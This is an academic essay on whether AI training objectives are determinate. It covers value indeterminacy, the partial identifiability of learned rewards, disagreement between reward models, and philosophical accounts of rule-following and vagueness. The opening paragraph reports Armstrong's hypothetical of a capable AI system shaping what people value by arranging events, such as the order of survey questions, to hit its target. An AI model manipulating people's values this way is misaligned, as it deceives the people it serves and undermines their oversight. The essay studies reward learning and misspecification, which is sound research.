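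Armstrong argues that if contingent events settle our values, a sufficiently capable AI system can change what we value by arranging those events. For example, a system might be asked to find out whether the public would let in communist journalists, and do better if the answer was yes. It would only have to ask about American journalists first. Yet if nothing is allowed to settle our values, a system that tries to maximise them has no definite target. Armstrong concludes that someone has to choose how to fill the gaps, and that this choice also depends on values. His example is whether our behaviour when drunk reveals what we truly want. He answers by asking "do you want it to?" and notes that the person deciding will probably be sober.

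### Goodhart's law without true values

Charlie Steiner, whose essays on value learning end with *Goodhart: Endgame*, credits Armstrong with many of the same ideas but states the denial more starkly. He writes that even exact knowledge of his brain's state might allow different inferences about what he wants. Several accounts of a person's desires can fit the same physical facts, and he thinks more than one can be acceptable.

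Steiner, too, means that no fact settles which account of what a person wants is right, and he distinguishes this from uncertainty about such a fact. Suppose one account gives a plan 10 points and another gives it 0. If exactly one account is true, and each is equally likely to be, the plan has an expected value of 5. If both are acceptable and no further fact favours either, neither has a 50% chance of being the true one, and an average of 5 is just one possible way to combine them.

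Steiner then restates Goodhart's law. In the usual version, which he calls "Absolute Goodhart", optimising a proxy leads to situations where the proxy and our true values diverge. In "Relative Goodhart" there are no true values to compare with, only different sets of values that one might reasonably infer from the same people, and optimisation leads to situations where these sets diverge. The two versions look the same on easy problems. Steiner says that the standard examples of Goodhart's law are mostly cases where people were simply wrong about what a system would do, and that assuming true values handles such cases well. He rejects that assumption for very unusual states of the world, where he thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down. He denies that these states contain some wonderful outcome that we would recognise if only we could describe it.

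Steiner's argument has a weak point, because if two methods of reading desires from a brain give different results, one of them may just be bad. To show that no fact exists, he needs several equally good methods and a standard for judging them. He proposes that the standard should depend on how people want others to model them, but finding that out already requires some way of modelling them. He admits that this is circular and considers it acceptable. Jones was in the same situation with Kripke's sceptic when she explained "plus" by "count". But she needed her further rule to prove that there was a fact all along, whereas Steiner only needs a reasonable way to proceed without one.

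### Principles that leave their application open

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes a narrower argument than Armstrong and Steiner, who write about human values in general. It concerns the written principles that companies use to train AI systems, and it comes from hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. Razeghi holds that a principle can be determinate while its application remains indeterminate. For example, "avoid harm" can be clear and still leave open which features of a situation matter, how broadly to read the principle and how much weight it should have against other principles.

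Razeghi relies on work by Buyl and colleagues, who sorted preference comparisons by whether the relevant principles from a list all favour one answer, conflict, or fail to settle the matter. A large share fell into the last two groups, where the annotator has to add a judgement that the principles do not supply. Razeghi limits his view to these cases. When annotators disagree even though the principles all favour one answer, he is inclined to say that somebody has misread or ignored them.

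However, a conflict between principles does not always leave a case unsettled. Suppose a company's principles are helpfulness and caution. Answer A scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for caution, and answer B scores 5 and 6. If helpfulness has weight w and caution has weight 1 − w, A's total is 4 + 4w and B's is 6 − w, so A is better whenever w is above 0.4. If the company has decided only that each principle should have at least 30% of the weight, w could be above or below 0.4, and the case is unsettled. If it has decided that helpfulness should have at least half the weight, A is better under every weighting it allows, despite the conflict.

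Razeghi's argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Armstrong's or Steiner's. It shows that the written principles often fail to determine an answer, though some of the hard cases he mentions are hard only because the relevant facts are unclear. Something else may still determine an answer. For example, the designers may have agreed on a weighting in a meeting and never written it down. The annotators' choices would not reveal whether the designers had done so. As Razeghi points out, a comparison records only which answer won, so a choice that the principles dictated looks the same in the data as one that the annotator had to make alone.

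## The view that the objective is fixed but hidden from the data

In one version of the vaccine example, the company had already decided on short explanations, but its annotators' comparisons did not show this. According to the third view of reward hacking, this is the usual situation, and training goes wrong because other rewards fit the data as well as the true reward does. On this view, the company has nothing left to decide, and the reward model may fit its data perfectly.

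Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of possible values. When the quantity is a reward, some rewards in the set are harmless substitutes for the true one, while others would lead a system to do something quite different.

### What a data source can reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat a source of data as a function f that maps the true reward R\* to the data it would produce, such as a ranking of every possible pair of clips. With unlimited data, a good learning method arrives at some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*). It cannot identify R\* more precisely, because every reward that meets this condition would produce the same data.

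Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with the reward. Let g(R) be the best policy under a reward R. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every reward R′,

f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*)

All the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behaviour, so the developer doesn't need to know which of them is true.

### Rewards that differ harmlessly

The simplest harmless change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. An agent that chooses 3 points over 2 will also choose 30 over 20.

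A less obvious one is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the potential be zero wherever the task is over. The reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′ then changes from R₁ to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

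Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer through a park or a tunnel. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 4 for the depot, 10 for the park, and 0 for both the tunnel and the customer.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to park | 0 | 5 |
| Park to customer | 10 | 0 |
| **Discounted total through the park** | 9 | 5 |
| Depot to tunnel | 2 | −2 |
| Tunnel to customer | 5 | 5 |
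| **Discounted total through the tunnel** | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The two rewards look very different, but both totals fall by 4, the potential of the depot. The other potentials cancel because the robot gains each one when it arrives at a place and loses it when it leaves. The park is better by 2.5 points under either reward.

Someone who watches the robot, or who compares whole journeys from the depot, would get the same data from both rewards. Comparing single steps would distinguish the two rewards, because the first step into the tunnel earns more than the first step into the park under the original reward and less under the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of such fragments, with noise that follows the Bradley-Terry formula, determine every reward except those of moves that can never happen.

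Like the learned reward that Marklund and colleagues described, shaping rewards an agent for reaching a promising position, but it also penalizes the agent for leaving. Under a shaped reward, their agent would have gained nothing by staying at a position that was only a means to its goal.

### Rewards that differ harmfully

Suppose a traveller wants an assistant to choose her trains. The slow train always arrives at six. The fast one has a tight connection, so it arrives at five half the time and at nine the other half. The developers ask her which arrival times she prefers, and she always answers correctly.

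| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive at five | 6 | 10 |
| Arrive at six | 5 | 2 |
| Arrive at nine | 1 | 1 |
| **Slow train, average** | 5 | 2 |
| **Fast train, average** | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Both rewards rank five above six and six above nine, so both fit every answer she could give. But an assistant that learned the alternative would put her on the fast train, and she would lose an average of 1.5 points a trip. Her answers show how she ranks the arrival times but not how much she prefers one to another, which matters when a choice involves risk. This is why Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons as insufficient.

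Her answers would be more informative if she made mistakes. If they followed the Bradley-Terry formula, she would choose five over six 73% of the time under the true reward and 99.97% of the time under the alternative, so we could tell the two rewards apart by repeating the question enough times. This works only if her mistakes follow the formula, and there is little reason to expect that they do. In practice, nobody will ask her the same question a thousand times either.

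Watching her choose trains has a different weakness. A reward could swap two of the true values, giving the fast train 1 for arriving at five and 6 for arriving at nine, while the slow train keeps its 5. The fast train's average would still be 3.5, so she would make the same choice. Suppose the railway then improves the connection, and the fast train arrives at five 90% of the time. Its average rises to 5.5 under the true reward, so she should now take it, but it drops to 1.5 under the swapped reward.

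One question would expose the absurd swapped reward, but her choices before the improvement could not. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for a wide range of data sources, including observed behaviour, a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can have any average values in a second environment for the actions whose effects differ there. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action, as they do here.

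### What removes the ambiguity

Since 2025, several papers have worked out which extra evidence would help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that watching an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough, and proposes letting the learner choose the environments. In the train example, suppose the traveller's choices reveal that the fast train is worth 3.5 on average when its connection works half the time and 5.5 when it works 90% of the time. Then the fast train must be worth 6 when the connection works and 1 when it fails.

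Filling other gaps in the data requires asking a different kind of question. Some reward models learn both an average score and a spread for each answer, and the spread could help represent uncertainty about how good the answer is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot identify both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Also judging each answer against two fixed thresholds removes the ambiguity.

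These results rely on knowing how people's choices depend on their rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) weakens that assumption by studying someone who is still learning to act well and whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. In general, such a person's behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each situation, not how the other actions rank, so inferring more about the reward requires stronger assumptions about the person.

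### Any reward can explain any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what happens if we make no such assumption. They split a person into a reward, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all her biases. An observer who knows everything she would ever do must still work out both the reward and the planner.

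Every possible reward is compatible with every possible pattern of behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

Suppose a diner always chooses cake over fruit. Here are four explanations:

| Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | Predicted choice | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Greedy: takes the higher reward | Cake | Cake |
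| −1 | 0 | Anti-greedy: takes the lower reward | Cake | Fruit |
| 0 | 0 | Indifferent: takes cake whatever the reward | Cake | Either |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Sweet-toothed: adds 0.6 to anything sweet, then takes the higher total | Cake | Fruit |

The second row reverses both the reward and the planner in the first. This changes nothing that anyone could observe, in this restaurant or any other, so watching her in more environments would not help to tell the two rows apart. If all rewards between −1 and 1 remain possible, an assistant that orders for her risks losing 2 points, the largest possible loss, whichever dish it picks. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no strategy can guarantee an expected loss below half the maximum.

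Reward models avoid this problem only because their developers choose a planner in advance. The Bradley-Terry formula is one such planner, and it assumes that annotators tend to pick the answer with the higher reward. If they tended to pick the lower one, the same data would yield the same scores with the signs reversed. Nobody believes annotators do that, but subtler alternatives are plausible. If annotators choose a long answer over a short one 88% of the time, the formula gives the long answer a lead of two points. But they might value the two equally and have a two-point bias towards length, or value the short one more by one point and have a three-point bias.

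A close fit does not show that the assumed planner is right, either. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that, under a standard model of noisy choice, the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward that fits the behaviour exactly. If someone picks tea 80% of the time and coffee 20%, rewards of −0.22 and −1.61 reproduce those percentages whether she likes tea or drinks it out of habit.

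### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour can generate that behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs can all be built from the behaviour with a few extra instructions, which makes them close to the simplest explanations possible. Reversing a pair also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible account of what someone wants is about as simple as its exact opposite.

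Explanations that are "about as simple" can still differ slightly in length, and that difference could matter. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, one that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. A preference for simplicity might therefore still identify the sensible pair if that pair were the simplest of all.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is not the simplest. It has to specify, for every situation, how far a person's behaviour falls short of what she wants, whereas the three degenerate pairs make this shortfall the same everywhere. People's biases are also intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from biases,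 despite centuries of interest in human rationality.

These considerations show that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture holds only if it is more complicated than the degenerate pairs. Human behaviour is also complicated, and its shortest description might include people's preferences and biases, since these help to produce it. If so, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible one. The proof that any reward can fit any behaviour still holds, but it is less certain that favouring simplicity cannot identify the sensible pair.

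A more specific assumption could replace simplicity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. This assumption would exclude the anti-greedy diner. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered it and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that no model of how preferences produce behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so it is important to know how much error an inference can tolerate.

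### Ignorance or no fact

Armstrong and Mindermann refer to the "true decomposition" of a person's behaviour, which suggests that the person has a definite objective and we don't know what it is. On this view, a diner either wants cake or doesn't, and we cannot tell which by watching her eat.

But they also call their result an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. An observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and cannot deduce these from observations alone. They take the fact that people often agree about one another's preferences as evidence that humans share such assumptions. If people adopt these assumptions rather than discover them, a community with different assumptions could attribute a different reward to the diner without making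 a mistake, because there would be no fact about the diner's reward for an observer to miss.

The natural objection is that behaviour isn't the only evidence of what a person wants. Two diners might act identically in every situation, one because she loves cake and the other because of a craving she wishes she didn't have, but their brains would presumably differ. Evolution counts against the anti-greedy planner, because an animal that reliably sought what it least wanted would have to want starvation in order to survive. Each diner could also think it over and say what she wants.

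*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) replies that what people say is also behaviour. An algorithm could treat all human writing like a dishonest politician's speeches, as evidence of what it suits the speaker to say. It could not use psychology papers as evidence about preferences until it had some idea of what a preference is. A similar problem arises with brains, since a complete wiring diagram would have no labels reading "preference" and "bias".

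However, nothing on a heart states its function either, and there is still a fact about what hearts do. We need assumptions to interpret almost any evidence, and this doesn't normally show that there is nothing to find. To establish that the objective is indeterminate, an argument would have to show that several rewards remain acceptable given all the relevant facts. Kripke's sceptic claims something of this kind about meaning, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds fixed only behaviour, not the other relevant facts.

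Armstrong denies that the result is a form of radical scepticism, and describes two possible outcomes. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of preferences and biases, and an algorithm can then make sense of the rest of what humans have written. The objective was hidden in this case, and these few labels are enough to reveal it. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are neither well defined nor well separated, and a more intelligent algorithm would do no better.

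His example for the pessimistic scenario is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to affect what people will pay, which he thinks is formally very close to a taste. Suppose a shopper offers £12 for a box of chocolates after writing down a high number and £6 after writing down a low one. We could say that the high number distorted her judgement, or the low one, or both. It is hard to see what in her brain would make one of these descriptions right, so this looks more like an unsettled case than a hidden fact. The anti-greedy diner is different, because nobody seriously doubts that people generally try to get what they want, even though behaviour alone does not prove it.

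### Same comparisons, different reward models

Real datasets are finite, so they leave more undetermined than the theorems require. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provided early evidence of this by training 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. The models in each group learned from the same task data and differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy on familiar kinds of example was almost identical. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further once reinforcement learning had pushed a policy towards outputs that one of them scored highly.

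Later experiments found large differences even between reward models that shared a starting point. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models used the same frozen language model and comparisons, and only their final scoring layers were trained separately. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about two points, which is large on the Bradley-Terry scale. Harmless constant offsets between the models did not explain all of this variance.

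The language model that a reward model is built on can affect which values the reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They cite an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured variants of "Freedom".

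Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, it largely disappeared. A reward model built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Most of these tests used one-word answers and fairly small models, so the 100,000 figure is unlikely to hold generally. But the researchers also found the same leaning in the original language models before any preference training, so it is hard to attribute the leaning to the comparisons.

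Disagreement between reward models shows that the data did not determine the scores, but not whether the objective did. Perhaps no developer had considered whether love is greater than freedom, in which case the language model's background settled a question that the objective left open. On the other hand, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rate text from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do, whatever preference data they learned from. A developer would probably not want an answer to score higher because of which model wrote it, so here the objective seems definite enough, and the comparisons failed to convey it.

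## What would make a reward model's verdict a mistake

A developer who calls it a mistake when a reward model favours text from its own language model needs some standard other than the reward model's scores. People who think the objective was settled assume that such a standard exists for almost every pair of outputs, while people who think it was never fully settled think some pairs have none. Where a standard does exist, something has to supply it. Philosophers who tried to answer Kripke's sceptic have proposed several candidates for a similar role, and one example shows how they differ.

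Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers factual questions well, and a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer is a confident yes. The other is a hesitant no, explaining that the wall is much too narrow to see from that distance. The reward model scores the false answer 7 and the correct one 4. Suppose also that the annotators and the company's designers, like many people, believe the false answer. Most people who know the facts would still call the reward model's ranking a mistake, and a good account of the standard for judging such rankings should explain why.

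### What the designers would choose

The simplest account is that the objective consists in the designers' dispositions, so the better of two answers is the one they would choose if they saw both. This covers more cases than a record of their actual choices, because people are disposed to choose between many answers they have never seen. But designers who believe a myth would choose a false answer that repeats it over a true one, and on this account a reward model that prefers the false answer is right.

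Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, illustrates the same problem with the word "horse". Someone who means horse by "horse" will also apply the word to a horsey-looking cow if the night is dark enough. If the word means whatever he is disposed to apply it to, then it means "horse or cow", and he has not made a mistake. This account gets his meaning wrong, and by definition it rules out any disposition to misuse a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an arithmetical version, in which Smith always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means by "+", she means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct.

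The central difficulty for dispositional accounts is that the obvious repair, ignoring dispositions that are mistakes, is circular. We can dismiss calling a cow a "horse" as a mistake only if we already know that the word means horse. Likewise, to dismiss the designers' choice of the false answer because they wanted true ones, we must already know the objective, which their dispositions were supposed to determine.

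The designers' dispositions also don't cover every case. No designer is disposed to choose between two programs of a billion lines each, because nobody could read them. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied to this kind of worry that a glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though no glass would survive the journey. Perhaps the designers likewise have dispositions that they can't show only because their lives are short and their memories small. In 1989 Boghossian thought it was up to Kripke to rule this out. He later argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the cases differ. The glass would still be an ordinary glass when it arrived, but a person would need an impossibly large brain to add the largest numbers. A person with a brain the size of the universe could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't give her the potential to become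 world champion.

### Better conditions for judging

The best reply to the problem of error is to count only what people would judge in conditions where they can't go wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed the conditions in which a person first learned the word. Others proposed conditions in which the mind works as it evolved to. More recently, Jared Warren has appealed to normal situations, in which nothing interferes with a person's thinking. Reiland (2024) explains in *Rule-Following II* that Warren also requires the disposition to be stable, so that checking and rechecking give the same response. None of these proposals refers to meaning, so they seem to avoid circularity.

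It works well for slips, because an exhausted annotator who clicks on the wrong answer is not in a normal situation. But the designers in the example may be rested, sober and careful. They could check their choice a dozen times and still pick the false answer, because they believe it.

Boghossian argues that no set of ideal conditions will work, because what people conclude from what they see depends on what else they believe. His example is Neil, who sees a currawong and takes it for a magpie. Neil may have the wrong idea of what magpies look like, or he may think that magpies are the only birds in the area. He may trust the Pope on everything and believe that the Pope has called this bird a magpie. Endlessly many beliefs could lead him to this error, and the ideal conditions would have to exclude them all without mentioning what any belief is about, since that is what the theory is meant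 to explain. But if someone could identify, in such neutral terms, which state of Neil's brain is the belief that only magpies live nearby, they would already have solved the problem of meaning.

This is a strong objection to explaining meaning in terms of something else, but a developer only wants to know what the company's objective requires, and she may use words like "true" and "believe" to find out. She can ask what the designers would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter over. They would know that nobody can see the wall from the Moon, so they would choose the true answer. This idealised reflection gives the right result, although it assumes that people mean things and have beliefs.

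It is less clear which idealisations are fair. As Boghossian remarks, a tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this doesn't show that the tortoise can overtake the hare. A designer who spent a year thinking about explanations of vaccines might come to prefer long ones, but it is unclear whether she would have discovered what she wanted all along or changed her mind. If she had read the same arguments in a different order, she might have ended up preferring short ones, just as Armstrong's survey respondents gave different answers when pollsters reversed the questions. Where equally reasonable ways of reflecting lead to different choices, several reward functions remain admissible. But any way of reflecting that includes learning the facts about the wall should lead designers who want true answers to reject the false answer.

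The role of reflection also depends on the kind of judgement. Boghossian contrasts shape, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, with pain, which people can judge authoritatively in the right circumstances. An objective can involve both kinds of question. Whether a goblin metaphor is charming plausibly depends on how attentive readers respond to it, but their responses don't affect whether the wall is visible from the Moon, and even the most careful reflection is only evidence about that.

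On Crispin Wright's account, a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends. OpenAI's best judgement would then settle how many goblins it had intended, but we would still have to decide whether a judgement made after seeing the goblins could count as its best.

### What a community accepts

The standard might be what other people generally accept, as in Kripke's sceptical solution. Wright defended a view of this kind in a 1980 book. Boghossian objects that a cow he mistakes for a horse on a dark night would also fool 17,000 people just like him. Many human errors are systematic. If everyone is disposed to call the same cow a horse, the community's dispositions, like an individual's, make "horse" mean "horse or cow".

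The Great Wall example has the same structure. Most of the community believes the myth, so the reward model's ranking meets the communal standard. Asking ten times as many people would only measure the wrong answer more precisely. The company can't restrict the survey to astronomers either, because the simple version of the view defines the standard as what the majority believes.

A more plausible version includes the community's methods as well as its opinions. People generally accept that a measurement or an astronaut's report overrides a popular belief about what is visible from the Moon. The false answer is an error by these methods, even if nobody has yet applied them. The problem of selection returns, because somebody still has to say which methods count, but it is much easier for factual questions, where people largely agree on how to check an answer. They have no comparable method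 for finding out whether a good explanation of vaccines has 100 words or 400.

### The most natural property that fits

David Lewis proposed in 1983 that the world itself helps determine what people mean. Some properties are more natural than others because they group together things that are really alike. Green, for example, is more natural than "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Lewis held that when several interpretations fit everything a person has said and done, the correct one assigns the most natural properties. Addition is therefore a better interpretation than quus, which is, in his words, "worse by a disjunction".

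Kripke objected that simplicity only helps us guess at a fact that something else must determine. As Reiland explains, Lewis makes naturalness part of what determines that fact. Naturalness would then rule out any reward function that tracks truth except in questions about the Great Wall, even if the function fitted all the company's examples.

Ordinary alternatives are harder to rule out. Suppose that in every example the company approved, the true answer was also the confident one. Truth and confidence both fit the examples, and truth is not obviously the more natural of the two. If confidence is more natural, the company wanted confident answers all along and the reward model is right. Other evidence, such as a public apology for a false answer, could avoid this result, but then what the company wanted is settled mostly by that evidence rather than by naturalness. The Stanford Encyclopedia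 of Philosophy also raises a problem about knowledge. People can usually say what they mean without working out which properties are most natural, and it is hard to see how they could if naturalness helps settle what they mean.

### Meaning as a basic fact

The last candidate is a fact about what the designers meant, one we can't explain in other terms. Kripke considered this proposal desperate, because it leaves the nature of such a fact "completely mysterious". Boghossian answers that failing to reduce meaning to something else doesn't show that meaning isn't real. The sceptic would also have to show that only reducible facts are real, or that there is something impossibly strange about facts of meaning.

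If he is right, the example is straightforward. The company wanted true answers, the confident answer is false, and the reward model was wrong to rank it higher. It would still be wrong if every designer, annotator and member of the public made the same choice. I find this the most convincing account of the example, but it helps little when people disagree about what an objective was. If two designers remember the aim differently, neither can settle the dispute by appealing to a basic fact. The account also doesn't imply that every objective is complete.

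### Borderline cases

Even a definite wish can contain a vague word. Suppose the company decides that explanations should be short. An explanation of 100 words is short and one of 5,000 is not. If adding one word could never make a short explanation too long to be short, we could add words one at a time and conclude that the 5,000-word explanation is short too. To avoid that conclusion in standard logic, we have to accept that there is an exact number of words beyond which an explanation is no longer short.

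Epistemicists, the best known being Timothy Williamson, accept this conclusion. They hold that the exact number exists but that we can't know it. Williamson's explanation is that the limit depends on how a great many people use the word. If it is 412 words, someone who guesses 412 is right only by luck, because a slight change in other people's usage would have moved the limit. An epistemicist therefore treats a borderline case as a case of underdetermination that no amount of data could remove.

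Many philosophers find this incredible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field denies that a rational man could fear that he has just passed the threshold into being old. Epistemicists can reply that someone who bet against every possible threshold would lose one of the bets, because a person who was once young does become old.

Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017) raises a more specific difficulty. If people in a society much like ours used "permissible" according to quite different principles, we would probably say that they disagree with us about what is permissible, not that they are talking about something else. If so, differences in usage don't move the boundary of "permissible", and Williamson's explanation of our ignorance fails for that word. This would matter for an objective such as "never help with anything impermissible".

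Supervaluationists, including Kit Fine in a 1975 paper, deny that there is a hidden number. In their view, it is true that there is a last short length, because every admissible way of making "short" precise has one. But no particular length is the last short one on all of them. Critics object that supervaluationists assert that there is a threshold without really meaning it. The debate continues, and in 2020 Fine challenged the logical possibility of a borderline case.

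Epistemicism closes only some of the gaps in an objective. It implies that there is a hidden answer when a wish contains a vague word, but not when there is no wish at all. Williamson holds that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. So if nobody at the company has even an implicit wish about the length of explanations, "the company wants the shorter answer" and "the company wants the longer answer" are both false, and an epistemicist can accept that.

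### Vehicles in the park

Some gaps appear only when something unexpected happens. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture" in the 1940s. For example, nobody had needed to decide whether a creature that had always seemed to be a cat would still be one if it grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to a rule against vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that this difficulty arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, which leaves their aim partly indeterminate. The people who banned vehicles had decided that peace in the park mattered more than the convenience of drivers, but they had not weighed it against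 a child's pleasure in a toy car. When a child brings a toy car to the park, someone has to choose between the two, and that choice makes the aim more definite.

A ban on false answers has similar limits. It clearly covers the answer about the Great Wall. But if a user asks the assistant to play a medieval astronomer, most designers would probably let the astronomer confidently explain that the Sun goes round the Earth. Suppose the user then asks the astronomer whether a comet is dangerous, and it is unclear whether the question is part of the game. The designers wanted to avoid misleading people, but they may never have weighed that against the pleasure of a game in which the astronomer stays in character.

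In a 1902 dictionary entry quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Sanders Peirce called a statement vague if it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible case as allowed or excluded, had he thought of it. By this strict test, the astronomer's answer about the comet falls in a gap only if it is intrinsically uncertain whether the designers would have allowed it.

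### The edge of the admissible set

If the objective is vague, the set of admissible reward functions has no sharp boundary either. For a company that wants short explanations, a limit of 300 or 500 words might be clearly admissible and one of 5,000 clearly inadmissible, but whether a limit of 700 is admissible may itself be a borderline question. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

The choice of admissible limits affects any count of clear errors. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 pairs in which the reward model scored the longer answer higher. If the limits run from 300 to 600 words, all the admissible functions might agree in reversing 40 of these rankings. If the limits run from 250 to 700 words, more functions have to agree, and the number might drop to 34. The reviewer could report between 34 and 40 clear errors, but the ends of that range are also slightly arbitrary.

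Some philosophers, including Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They point out that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that such phrases are confusing but meaningful. Even if the defenders are right, we can still distinguish clear errors from unsettled cases, just as noon is still day although nobody can say when twilight begins. The answer about the Great Wall is far from borderline.

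### What a developer could measure

The candidates lead to different measurements, and they don't all count the false answer as an error when everyone believes it.

| What supplies the standard | Is the false answer an error? | What a developer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' dispositions | No | Which answer the designers choose |
| Ideal reflection | Yes, if it includes learning the facts | What they choose once informed, and whether different ways of informing them lead to the same choice |
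| Community | No by majority opinion, yes by accepted methods of checking | Agreement in a large sample, or the result of the check |
| Natural properties | Unclear | How simply one can describe each property that fits, in some chosen language |
| A basic fact of meaning | Yes | Nothing directly, though what designers say and do is evidence |

The most useful of these measurements is probably whether designers change their choices after learning something relevant. Designers who chose an answer saying the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will withdraw that choice and call it a mistake if someone shows them that it isn't. A designer who prefers long explanations of vaccines may have no mistake to correct, however much she learns about vaccines and readers.

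This also suggests a practical answer to what Reiland, following the philosopher Andrea Guardo, calls the privilege problem. Even if we could identify the dispositions that involve no mistakes, why should only those count? A developer can reply that the designers themselves reject the other dispositions. But people sometimes withdraw a good judgement after hearing a clever bad argument, so a change of mind is evidence of an error but doesn't prove one.

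### Whether the two theories lead to different actions

An epistemicist and a supervaluationist could agree on all these measurements and still treat the remaining borderline cases differently. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, compares the two approaches with a thought experiment. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine from which someone called Omega will emerge. If Alpha gives up his money now, Omega will be rich.

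| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha invests | +100 | −100 |
| Alpha keeps the money | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gives Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival, he should invest, because the expected value is 0 if he invests and −40 if he keeps the money. If it is instead indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, an epistemicist thinks there is a hidden answer and can do the same calculation. With even odds, Alpha should invest every time, as long as Omega's riches are worth more than 20 points. On Williams's supervaluationist theory, Alpha may do either, because each choice is best on one admissible way of settling who Omega is. If he faced the same offer repeatedly, with no memory of earlier ones, he would sometimes invest and sometimes not.

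The difference would show up in a choice between a short answer and a long one. Suppose one of two admissible reward functions scores the short answer 8 and the long one 5, and the other does the reverse. An epistemicist who thinks each function equally likely to be correct gives both answers an average of 6.5. If the short answer also loads slightly faster, adding 0.1 to its score on both functions, she must choose it. On Williams's theory in *Indeterminate Oughts*, a company may choose any option that is not definitely wrong. The long answer still scores higher on the second function, 8 to 5.1, so the company may choose either.

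This freedom creates a problem over time. Suppose the company starts with the fast short answers and switches to long ones, which score higher on the second function. Later it returns to short answers but keeps the slower system, because this option scores 8 on the first function and the long answers score 5. Each step was permissible, yet the company now has its original short answers on a slower system, which is worse on both functions than where it started. Williams therefore holds that the first choice binds later ones. By choosing long answers, the company decides what counts as a good explanation, and it should act on that judgement from then on.

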